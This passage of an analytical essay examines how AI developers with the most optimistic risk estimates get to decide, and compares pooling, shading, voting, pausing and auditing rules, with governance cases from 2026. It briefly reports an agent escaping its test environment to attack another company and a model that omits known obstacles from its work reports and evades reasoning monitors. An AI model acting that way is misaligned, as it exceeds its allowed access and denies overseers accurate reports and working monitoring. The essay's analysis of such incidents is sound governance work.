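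A developer might instead have expected trouble and decided in advance to stop when it came, or it might have feared regulators, lawsuits or bad publicity more than the danger itself. We would need the company's internal forecasts from before the incidents to distinguish these explanations.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before releasing the model. The companies that limited access to their strongest hacking tools also acted on test results before release. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, which had found 81 previously unknown and serious flaws in the Firefox browser, only to approved security customers. These decisions show that the leaders don't always need an accident to be careful. However, they seem to need a specific warning about a specific system, since they built these systems even though their general estimates of catastrophe risk had been high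 years earlier.

The incidents may also weaken the selection effect, because developers can learn something from them before any catastrophe. An agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company is a small failure of control, and its causes may resemble those of a catastrophic one. The leaders run the most capable agents, so they tend to see such failures first and can correct their risk estimates before their rivals do.

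It is less clear how long the correction lasted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks after the reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In the accompanying safety document, which Zvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI classed it as the first model it had released to outsiders with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement, and described its safeguards as the strongest yet. On most tests of alignment, which check whether a model pursues the aims its makers intend, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi argues that similar scores amount to losing ground, because the challenge grows as models improve. Gray Swan's low figure for cheating counts in the model's favor.

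The pauses also roughly test the claim that a developer that stops will lose its place. Before the September pause, OpenAI was slightly ahead on another capability index, where GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top of that index, according to Zvi and Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). OpenAI may have lost a small advantage, but it stayed in the leading group. However, the pauses lasted only weeks, and Anthropic was holding back some of its own training in the same period, so they don't show what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

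By early December, the companies were still calling for restraint while competing. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing the frontier, which proposed legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken alone, and OpenAI had agreed to a form of outside evaluation from within the company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models in the preceding weeks.

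### Whether reckless companies fall behind

Yudkowsky and Soares reject some people's hope that reckless companies will also be incompetent and so drop out of the race, citing Volkswagen and Boeing. If that hope were right, selection for skill would partly offset selection for optimism. If Anyone Builds It adds an example from AI. In July 2025, xAI won a contract from the American defense department while the most advanced version of its chatbot, Grok, was calling itself Adolf Hitler.

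The example shows that a company can keep its customers after a public failure. It doesn't show that carelessness helped xAI build better models, and the company's later record suggests that it didn't. Between the winter and summer editions of the safety index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade. In late November 2026, it had no model in Arena's overall top ten, and its Grok 4.7 ranked 29th for building web pages. One company's decline is no more conclusive than the survival of Volkswagen and Boeing, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that the most careless developers were not the most capable.

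Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the more cautious companies are reckless too, and that Anthropic looks good because observers judge it against its competitors. They accuse it of having only vague plans and of changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it can't meet them. The Future of Life Institute's panel graded companies against absolute standards, and its results partly support this argument. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, but no company did better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more powerful systems.

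## Pooling and deference rules in theory

Nobody can yet say which developer's risk estimate is right, but developers could adopt a rule that stops the one with the lowest estimate from deciding for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues propose such a rule as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Under their principle of conformity, actors who care about the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. The principle applies equally when each actor can block an action.

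"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes three ways to follow the principle of conformity. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. Each can correct its own estimate (shading). Or each can keep its own opinion but let the group decide what to do, which the paper summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought".

Sharing evidence is the best approach when it succeeds, because everyone then acts on the group's best joint estimate. But it takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. The evidence may also be dangerous to spread, and with AI it may be a trade secret. Even people who have seen all the evidence often disagree.

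### Raising the bar for acting

Shading requires no communication. In the basic model of the unilateralist's curse, each actor sees the true value V* plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the actors know that, before anyone looks at the evidence, V* follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1.

An actor whose estimate is 0.54 should expect a value of 0.27, halfway between that estimate and its starting assumption of zero, because its evidence is exactly as reliable as the assumption. If nobody else could act, it should go ahead with this or any other estimate above zero.

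When a second actor follows the same policy, the first actor's choice matters only if the second holds back. The first actor should therefore value the action as if the second actor's estimate were below the threshold. If the first actor's own estimate is 0.54, this lowers the action's expected value from 0.27 to zero, so 0.54 is the lowest estimate on which either actor should act.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, where "win" means being the actor whose decision counts:

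P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win).

When the true value V* is low, the other actors' estimates are more likely to fall below the bar, so an actor with a given estimate is more likely to win. The best bar, T, is the estimate at which an actor expects a value of zero if all the others' estimates are lower. Bostrom and colleagues find that T rises from 0 for a single actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The same method gives 1.13 for five.

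If five actors use this bar, the chance that at least one acts falls from 58% to 8% when V* = −1, but only from almost 100% to 95% when V* = +1.

The same idea works for risk estimates. In the earlier example, building was worthwhile only if the risk was below 5%, and the lowest of five estimates was 1.16 log-odds too low on average. A developer with no other information about the risk should therefore add 1.16 to the log-odds of its estimate before comparing it with 5%, which means building only if the uncorrected estimate is below about 1.6%. If all five developers do this, the chance that at least one of them builds falls from 72% to 13% when the true risk is 10%. When the true risk is 2%, and building is the right choice, the chance is still 93%.

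But shading requires each actor to know roughly how many others there are. If five actors each believe they have only one rival and use a bar of 0.54, the chance of a harmful action at V* = −1 is 27%. Each actor also has to know whether the others shade. If one of two actors goes ahead on any positive estimate, the other should raise its bar from 0.54 to 0.84, because the first actor's holding back is stronger evidence that the action is harmful than a careful actor's would be.

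A single careful developer makes little difference. If only one of five shades, the chance of a harmful action falls from 58% to about 51%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can reason this way in practice, and even experienced bidders often failed to do so in the experiments described earlier.

### Why rational people can still disagree

Shading would be unnecessary if developers could reach agreement by comparing their estimates. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must have equal estimates if those estimates are common knowledge, even if the two have seen completely different evidence. Having the same prior means that they assigned the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

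The proof considers all the situations the first person might be in, given everything that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's estimate is the same in all of these situations, so it must also equal the average over them. By the same reasoning, the second person's estimate equals the average too. Both people started from the same probabilities, so the average is the same for both and their estimates must match.

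Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

If each person has seen several tosses and neither knows how many the other saw, exchanging estimates once may not be enough. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail gives the same estimate, 2/3, as someone who has seen only one head. Each might then trust their own tosses more, since the other's estimate could be based on a single toss. They would have to keep announcing revised estimates until the two estimates matched.

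Two people can know each other's risk estimates and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, and a disaster happens in the first and the fourth. Ann can tell only whether they are in one of the first two or one of the last two, so she always puts the risk at 1/2. Ben can tell only whether they are in the fourth, so in the first situation he puts the risk at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate there, but they disagree because Ben can't rule out the third situation, where Ann would not know his estimate. If Ben announced his estimate and then Ann announced hers, Ben could rule out the third situation and would agree with her.

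AI developers meet few of these conditions. They would have to believe each other's statements, and companies with money at stake have reasons to exaggerate. They would also need the same prior. Suppose one developer starts with a 1% chance that a kind of AI is dangerous and another starts with 20%. They then share evidence that is three times as likely if the AI is dangerous as if it is not. The first moves to about 3% and the second to 43%, though both have used the evidence correctly. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* adds that people with the same prior can still disagree if they don't all know what that prior is.

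Scholars disagree about whether rational people can have different priors. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. But Aumann notes that people who respect each other do disagree, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), argues that rational people with different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from. Hanson sees no reason to trust your own prior more than other people's unless you think the process that produced yours was better at finding the truth.

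A leading developer can't defend a low risk estimate just by saying that it started from different assumptions. It would have to explain why those assumptions are more reliable, and not just the ones that the race happened to favor.

### Five actors under different rules

Developers who can't agree can still follow a rule about who decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare several rules by their average payoff for five actors. Using the same errors, we can calculate how often each rule leads to a harmful action (V* = −1) and to a beneficial one (V* = +1).

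| Rule | Chance of acting when V* = −1 | Chance of acting when V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | almost 100% |
| Anyone may act, and all shade | 8% | 95% |
| One fixed actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| At least four of five must agree | 0.3% | 82% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Apart from shading, the table assumes that everyone reports or votes according to their own estimate.

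Bostrom and colleagues' example of a fixed decider is the tallest person in the group. Height is unrelated to optimism, so this rule removes the selection effect and leaves only one person's ordinary error. The example shows that how a group picks its decider can matter more than the decider's skill. If the developer with the lowest risk estimate decided, the chance of a harmful action would again be 58%.

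Averaging the estimates works best because their errors partly cancel out. A majority vote uses less information, since a strong objection counts no more than a weak one, but it does nearly as well. It also limits the effect of an extreme estimate.

Unanimity prevents almost every harmful action, but it also blocks 58% of the beneficial ones. A group that is especially worried about harm would do better to average its estimates and set a higher threshold for acting. If the five acted only when their average was above 0.8, they would take the harmful action 0.003% of the time and the beneficial one 67% of the time, which improves on unanimity in both respects.

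All of these rules work less well when the actors share errors. If half the variance in the errors is common to all five, averaging still leaves a 10% chance of the harmful action, compared with 41% if anyone may act. Actors should therefore form their own opinions before they combine them. A commenter on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who don't usually think alike, and worries that pressure not to act alone will also discourage independent thinking. The commenter advises actors to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan.

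If the actors can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if it thinks a majority would approve. Bostrom and colleagues expect this to help even when the predictions are imperfect, provided the most optimistic actors realize they are more optimistic than the rest. The rule would not restrain a leading developer that believes its rivals privately agree with it.

### Developers that stay outside

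Even a strict rule can't stop an actor that doesn't follow it. If four of the five actors accept a rule that never allows a harmful action, but the fifth acts on its own estimate, the chance of the harmful action at V* = −1 is back to 16%. If two actors don't follow the rule, the chance is 29%.

These figures apply when the outsiders are no more optimistic than the others. But a developer has the most reason to stay out if it expects the group to hold it back, so the outsider is likely to be an optimist. If the most optimistic of the five stays out, the chance of a harmful action is 58%, the same as with no rule.

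Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each start a geoengineering project. Four promise to accept the result of a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding the fifth nation, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom. Exclusion might also encourage nations to promise to accept the result, although a nation that plans to ignore the vote loses little by being excluded.

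A group can also defer to existing laws or customs, which is easier to organize because people already accept them. National laws, however, may only shift the problem from developers to governments. If every developer obeys its own government but governments judge the risk separately, the government that sees the least danger is the most likely to allow the project.

### Who gets a vote

A vote among developers leaves out those who gave up on the project because they thought it was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out this bias toward going ahead, and we can estimate its size.

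Suppose ten organizations estimate the value of an action, and the five with the lowest estimates drop out. The middle estimate among the remaining five is the third highest of the original ten, which is 0.66 standard deviations too optimistic on average. At V* = −1, a majority of these five would wrongly approve the action about 20% of the time, compared with 3% for five organizations picked at random. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds and the true risk is 10%, the middle risk estimate of the remaining five would be about 5.5%.

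The vote would look fair to the five developers, who could report honestly and find that most of them agreed. To tell whether it was skewed, they would need to know who had left the field and whether fear of a catastrophe was the reason.

Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone competent to judge the action, or to everyone it would affect. The first proposal is meant to improve the estimates, while the second rests on the moral claim that three actors shouldn't decide for millions. They don't choose between the two proposals, but they note that a vote among only the actors able to take the action has a practical advantage, because those actors are often easy to identify.

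Opening the vote to volunteers could create the opposite bias, since people worried about AI are more likely to ask for a say. Choosing voters at random from a list of qualified people would avoid both biases, although someone would still have to decide who qualifies.

### False reports

Developers that know how a rule combines their estimates may have reason to lie about them. In the first example of the selection argument, five developers put the risk at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%, and building was worthwhile only below 5%. If the group averages the estimates in log-odds, it gets about 9%, and nobody builds. But if the developer at 4% reports 0.1%, the average falls to 4.5% and the group approves the project.

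Averaging the percentages themselves makes this harder, since even a report of 0% lowers the average only from 10% to 9.2%. But it gives pessimists more influence. If the developer at 16% reports 90%, the average rises to about 25%.

The median, or middle estimate, stays at 10% under both tactics, because a developer already on one side of the median can't move it by going further in the same direction. The median is therefore safer than the average if developers are likely to exaggerate. It did only slightly worse in the table above, where a majority vote, which amounts to using the median, allowed the harmful action 3% of the time and the average allowed it 1% of the time.

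In ordinary forecasting, organizers can discourage false reports by rewarding people whose predictions turn out to be accurate. They can't test estimates of catastrophe risk this way until it is too late. Under a pooling rule, they could instead ask for predictions about smaller events, such as whether an AI system will escape its test environment within six months, and check those.

### Strategic votes under unanimity

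Even voters who want the same outcome may have reason not to follow their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed this for juries that must agree unanimously. In their model, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury, contrary to the common belief that the rule protects innocent defendants.

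A juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted to convict. If they have, they probably saw strong evidence of guilt, so a juror who thought the defendant was innocent has reason to doubt that impression and vote to convict too. But if every juror reasons this way, the others' votes no longer show what they thought.

Shading also applies to a veto. Under unanimity, a developer's no vote changes the result only when all the others vote yes, so the developer should allow for the likelihood that it is the most pessimistic. In the model with five actors, each should block the action only if its estimate is below −1.13. The group would then take the harmful action 5% of the time and the beneficial one 92% of the time. Unanimity still works reasonably well with this adjustment, but it loses most of the protection that led the group to choose it.

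The result is worse if the evidence is a simple yes or no. Suppose five developers must agree unanimously to a release that is equally likely to be good or bad, with equal stakes, and each runs one safety test that is right 84% of the time. In the equilibrium where all follow the same strategy, a developer whose test shows danger still votes for release 54% of the time. The group approves a bad release about 8% of the time and a good one 68% of the time. Honest majority voting on the same tests would approve a bad release 3% of the time and a good one 97% of the time. With twelve developers under unanimity, the chance of approving a bad release rises to 11%.

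However, this result depends heavily on the assumption of equal stakes. If a bad release is 19 times as harmful as a good one is beneficial, a developer whose test shows danger votes for release only 14% of the time, and the group approves a bad release 0.15% of the time. Strategic voting is therefore less of a problem for catastrophe risk if all the voters take the full loss into account.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups' decisions didn't fit the theory as well as the individual votes did. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* extends the theory to include discussion before the vote and the possibility of a mistrial, and defends unanimity under those conditions. An AI agreement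 could copy both features by having developers discuss their evidence before voting and by following a failed vote with more tests rather than a permanent ban.

### Developers that want different things

The principle of conformity is meant for people who want the common good, but competing companies also want to win. A pooling rule can't stop a developer that already knows the risk and builds because it counts only its own losses. A deference rule could, but only if the developer had a reason to sign up and couldn't leave when the group decided against it.

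A developer might agree to a pooling or deference rule to restrain its rivals, as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's race model would have reason to do. But those firms would be trying to avoid harm to themselves, so they could still agree on a pace that is too fast for everyone else.

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) designed a rule for actors with different interests. His example is also geoengineering. Particles that block sunlight are so cheap, at perhaps $8 billion a year, that one threatened country could cool the whole planet. Countries prefer different amounts of cooling, and if nobody can easily reverse it, the country that wants the most gets its way. Weitzman calls that country the free driver.

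Weitzman assumes that each unit of geoengineering above a country's preferred level causes it a loss of λ, and each unit below that level causes a loss of 1 − λ. If too much is worse than too little, λ is more than one half. Countries can find the level with the lowest total loss by using a simple voting rule, in which raising the amount requires a share λ of the votes and lowering it requires only 1 − λ. He suggests λ = 3/4, so an increase needs three-quarters of the votes and a reduction needs one-quarter.

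Suppose five equally large countries want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units. Without a rule, the country that wants 10 imposes it on everybody. Under Weitzman's rule, the group settles at 1. Four of the five countries would vote to raise the amount from 0 to 1, which is enough. Only three would vote to go from 1 to 2, which is too few, and only one would vote to go back to 0, which is also too few. The total loss is 3.75 at 1 unit, 4.5 at the median of 2, and 25.5 at 10.

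The rule has two advantages for AI. It is hard to manipulate by lying, for the same reason the median is. Weitzman's proposal also allocates votes in proportion to population, so countries that can't do geoengineering still have a say. A similar vote on AI would not be limited to the optimists who stayed in the race.

But the rule produces a compromise between preferences, not an accurate estimate of a risk. If most voters underestimate the danger, they will choose too much, and a supermajority requirement can only partly correct that. The costs also differ for AI. Weitzman thinks the free-driver problem may be easier to solve than cutting greenhouse gas emissions, because countries don't have to divide up an expensive burden. An AI developer that holds back, however, gives up revenue and may want compensation.

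Weitzman acknowledges that his result depends on every country having the same λ and that the value of 3/4 is somewhat arbitrary. He calls the scheme almost surely naive, partly because binding international votes are so rare. He would like countries to settle λ before they know who will want geoengineering most. For AI, this would mean agreeing on the required majority before one developer has a clear lead.

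A rule that helps developers cooperate could also help them collude at everyone else's expense. The 2013 working paper by Bostrom and colleagues gives the example of mafia bosses who can each wreck their cartel by leaving it, where society is better off if they find it hard to stay together. Developers who meet to slow down a dangerous project could also agree to protect their profits, which is another reason to give outsiders a vote.

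### Lone actors who did good

History gives reasons to doubt the principle even among people who want the common good. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if people had always followed it, they might have prevented much of what we now regard as progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The 2013 version of their paper adds that, by this principle, Galileo should perhaps have obeyed the Church, an implication it calls embarrassing.

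*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that in most fields the benefits of acting alone are far larger than the costs. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov as people who did good by acting on their own judgment. According to the post, loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, so a general rule in favor of conformity would slow progress further. The post accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but says that people already understand the dangers there and that anyone who wants to stop an action should argue from its specific harms.

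These examples don't all fit the model. A commenter under the post points out that the principle assumes a shared idea of the common good, which Galileo and the Church may not have had. That assumption is also doubtful for the Pentagon Papers, since many of those who kept them secret had taken part in the policies they exposed. It fails even more clearly for Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. Petrov is a poor example for a different reason, because he is famous for holding back. As a Soviet officer in 1983, he judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false and did not raise the alarm.

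The choice of voters also matters. Bostrom and colleagues think Ellsberg might have won the imagined vote on the Pentagon Papers if it had included the American public.

They also suspect that people remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. One of their cases is hard to classify as either. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. The record is also biased for irreversible catastrophes, because nobody would survive to report a case in which a lone actor destroyed humanity.

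In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues offer two explanations for how lone actors could have done more good than harm. The first is luck. Many separate decisions to pursue science may have amounted to a single large bet that knowledge would be beneficial, and the bet succeeded. Past luck is no reason to keep betting the same way, so people should now adopt the principle. The second is that earlier societies were too obedient, and the unilateralist's curse partly made up for this. In that case, the principle would help only where excessive obedience has disappeared. They think this may have happened in science, which now rewards originality and being first. AI companies reward the same things, so they have little excuse to ignore the principle even if the second explanation is right.

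Armstrong defends lone actors on different grounds, arguing that society often doesn't need every individual to judge well because institutions catch the mistakes. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should pass it on, even though competitors may have rejected similar molecules, because later trials exist to find such problems. Similarly, most entrepreneurs may overestimate their chances, but society can still benefit from their attempts. Armstrong also expects long international negotiations to stop any one city from starting a geoengineering project that the rest of the world opposes.

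This defense depends on someone checking the decision later. In the 1920s, governments weren't equipped to regulate pollution, so nothing stopped the makers of leaded gasoline when they misjudged its safety. Armstrong also mentions experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous. The main worry was a small chance of an extreme disaster, but scientists assessed the experiments with ordinary internal reviews, often by colleagues with similar priorities. For the same reason, he doesn't expect existing institutions to catch mistakes about future AI.

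His argument suggests that pooling matters most when an AI company's own decision is the last check before irreversible harm. The case for shading or deferring is much weaker when regulators can withdraw the product, because a misjudgment then does relatively little harm and a vote among rivals would mostly cause delay.

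## Rules tried in other sciences and proposed for AI

A voting rule helps only if developers obey it, and real agreements differ in how strictly they bind developers. We can judge whether an agreement counters the selection of optimists by asking whose estimate decides, whether the most optimistic developer has to comply, whether those who chose not to build have a say in the decision, and what happens when someone refuses to comply. Some agreements pool estimates or give the decision to someone else, while others only add information, which a developer can ignore.

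### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in rodents, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object to the plan. Berg wasn't convinced at first, but he asked colleagues, found he couldn't rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment.

Methods for making recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms, soon became easy enough for many laboratories to use. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues on a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment while other work continued. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA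 that can copy itself inside bacteria.

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They disagreed about the danger, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the pause without new restrictions. Lawyers at the meeting warned that laboratories could face lawsuits if someone fell ill, which seems to have made the scientists more willing to accept limits. On the last day, nearly all of them agreed to keep a few experiments off limits and resume the rest, with stricter precautions for those judged riskier. These precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued similar guidelines for the research it funded.

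Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium. It was easier to observe than a similar pause in AI would be. The people who asked for it included leaders of the field, who were giving up experiments they could have done first. The pause was short and covered a narrow range of work. A laboratory that broke it would have risked its reputation and perhaps its grants for almost no revenue. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, opened only in 1976.

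At first, the moratorium let the more worried scientists decide for everybody. The decision then moved to a larger group at Asilomar, and later to a funding agency under the guidelines. The public had little say, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier research at its universities while a panel of residents reviewed it. The panel eventually let the work go ahead with extra precautions, but by then the biologist Tom Maniatis had taken his research from Harvard to California, where the city's halt did not apply.

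Biologists came to think they had overestimated the danger, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s. The absence of a disaster can't show whether they were right, since the precautions may have helped prevent one.

Voluntary restraint has also failed in biology. In 2015, the organizers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos before scientists had resolved the safety questions. Three years later, He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Nearly every other scientist had held back, but this did not prevent the births, as the unilateralist's curse model predicts.

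### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter left the details to be settled case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is close enough and safe enough, so the promise restrains it only when it already considers the rival safe. Keeping the promise would remove OpenAI from the race, which might give the rival more time for testing. But it would not correct the leader's risk estimate. In the earlier example with estimates from 4% to 16%, if the developer at 10% joined the one at 4%, the more optimistic developer would have the staff and computing power of both. Their two estimates would affect the decision equally only if they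 also agreed to make it jointly.

OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 overtaking each other on capability rankings, with no sign that either would stop to help the other.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

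The signatories argued that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each has a reason not to. As in the race models, the problem would exist even if every company judged the risk correctly.

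The letter avoided the subject of how likely catastrophe is, so it did not pool the signatories' risk estimates. Nate Soares complained that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a greater than 90% chance of destroying civilization, and that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge would close it immediately. He also thought the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer either to AI agents hacking companies today or to the end of humanity. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, defends the vagueness because it let people sign without agreeing how dangerous AI is.

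A count that Zvi quotes, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Many senior people signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But nobody can tell from the count what the others believe, since they may have stayed silent out of optimism, caution about their jobs or lack of interest. People who had left because they were worried, or who had never joined, could not sign as employees.

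In September, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI went further and urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development. In their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they said coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Evaluators inside the companies

That same month, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company would first give independent evaluators the same access to its systems as its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits, with government help where necessary. Finally, authoritarian governments would join, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

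Anthropic took the first step alone and promised the evaluators permanent access, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman said OpenAI would adopt the same approach. Musk agreed with Amodei in general, but expected companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research. Withholding capabilities would do little about dangers that arise during training.

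The evaluators can check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. They can only examine and report, so the company still acts on its own estimate of the risk. But an evaluator who had worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI could compare their precautions, which neither company can do alone, and tell each whether it had good reason to think itself safer than the other. This could shrink the saviour premium, though confidentiality agreements could prevent such comparisons.

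In November, Amodei (2026) moved on to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei presents his five elements as a minimum for an effective law. Amodei also rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends heavily on how companies build and test their systems. The risk does depend on this to the extent that precautions work, but a developer that overrates its own precautions would believe the same thing. Zvi objects that Anthropic must assume good management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and that its attempt to set an example also encourages others to race.

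Anthropic has argued for giving governments the authority to intervene when companies deploy dangerous systems. Unlike giving evaluators access, such a law would transfer the decision about deployment from the company to the government.

### A joint pause after a failed test

*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes how companies could agree in advance on when to pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and the other developers are notified and pause related work. They resume once adequate precautions are in place.

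Under this rule, every developer acts on the most worrying result, which reverses the usual selection. Suppose five developers each test a similar model, and the tests' errors are independent. If the danger is real and each test has a 60% chance of finding it, at least one test will find it 99% of the time. If there is no danger but each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, all five developers will pause needlessly 23% of the time. The developers can accept more false alarms if the pauses are short.

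The rule protects people only if every developer runs serious tests. A developer that expects its model to be safe may test it less, and one outside the agreement can keep working. Companies that agree with each other to stop work may also break competition law, a problem that Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised when he signed the July letter.

### The White House accord and the choice of auditor

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all three.

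The accord reaches beyond the most careful companies, since xAI signed it despite its failing safety grade. But it is voluntary, and none of the Chinese developers signed. The text, which The Western Journal quotes in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, leaves open whether the promises should later become law, and they had not by early December. A new federal task force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due by about the beginning of February 2027.

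Business Standard, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. If each company chooses its own auditor, selection can again favor optimists. Suppose five honest auditors estimate the chance that a company's controls will fail, the true chance is 10%, and their errors are the same size as the developers' in the earlier example. If the company hires the most optimistic one, that auditor will typically put the chance at 3.4%.

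*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this problem in financial ratings. In the model, companies can collect several ratings of an investment and publish only the best. The published ratings are too favorable even if every rating agency is right on average. The bias is largest for complicated investments, because the agencies disagree more about them, and frontier AI systems are at least as hard to rate.

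Audits can become more accurate when the company being audited doesn't choose or pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors submitted far fewer readings that falsely showed pollution within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Auditing AI developers for catastrophe risk would be harder, because no instrument can measure that risk and a second auditor might repeat the first one's mistake.

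### Laws and the power to overrule

Illinois law requires outside audits of frontier AI developers. An audit mainly adds information. An auditor may find that a company has broken its own safety plan, which gives the authorities or the public a reason to act. But a company that has followed its plan may pass even if the plan is based on too low a risk estimate.

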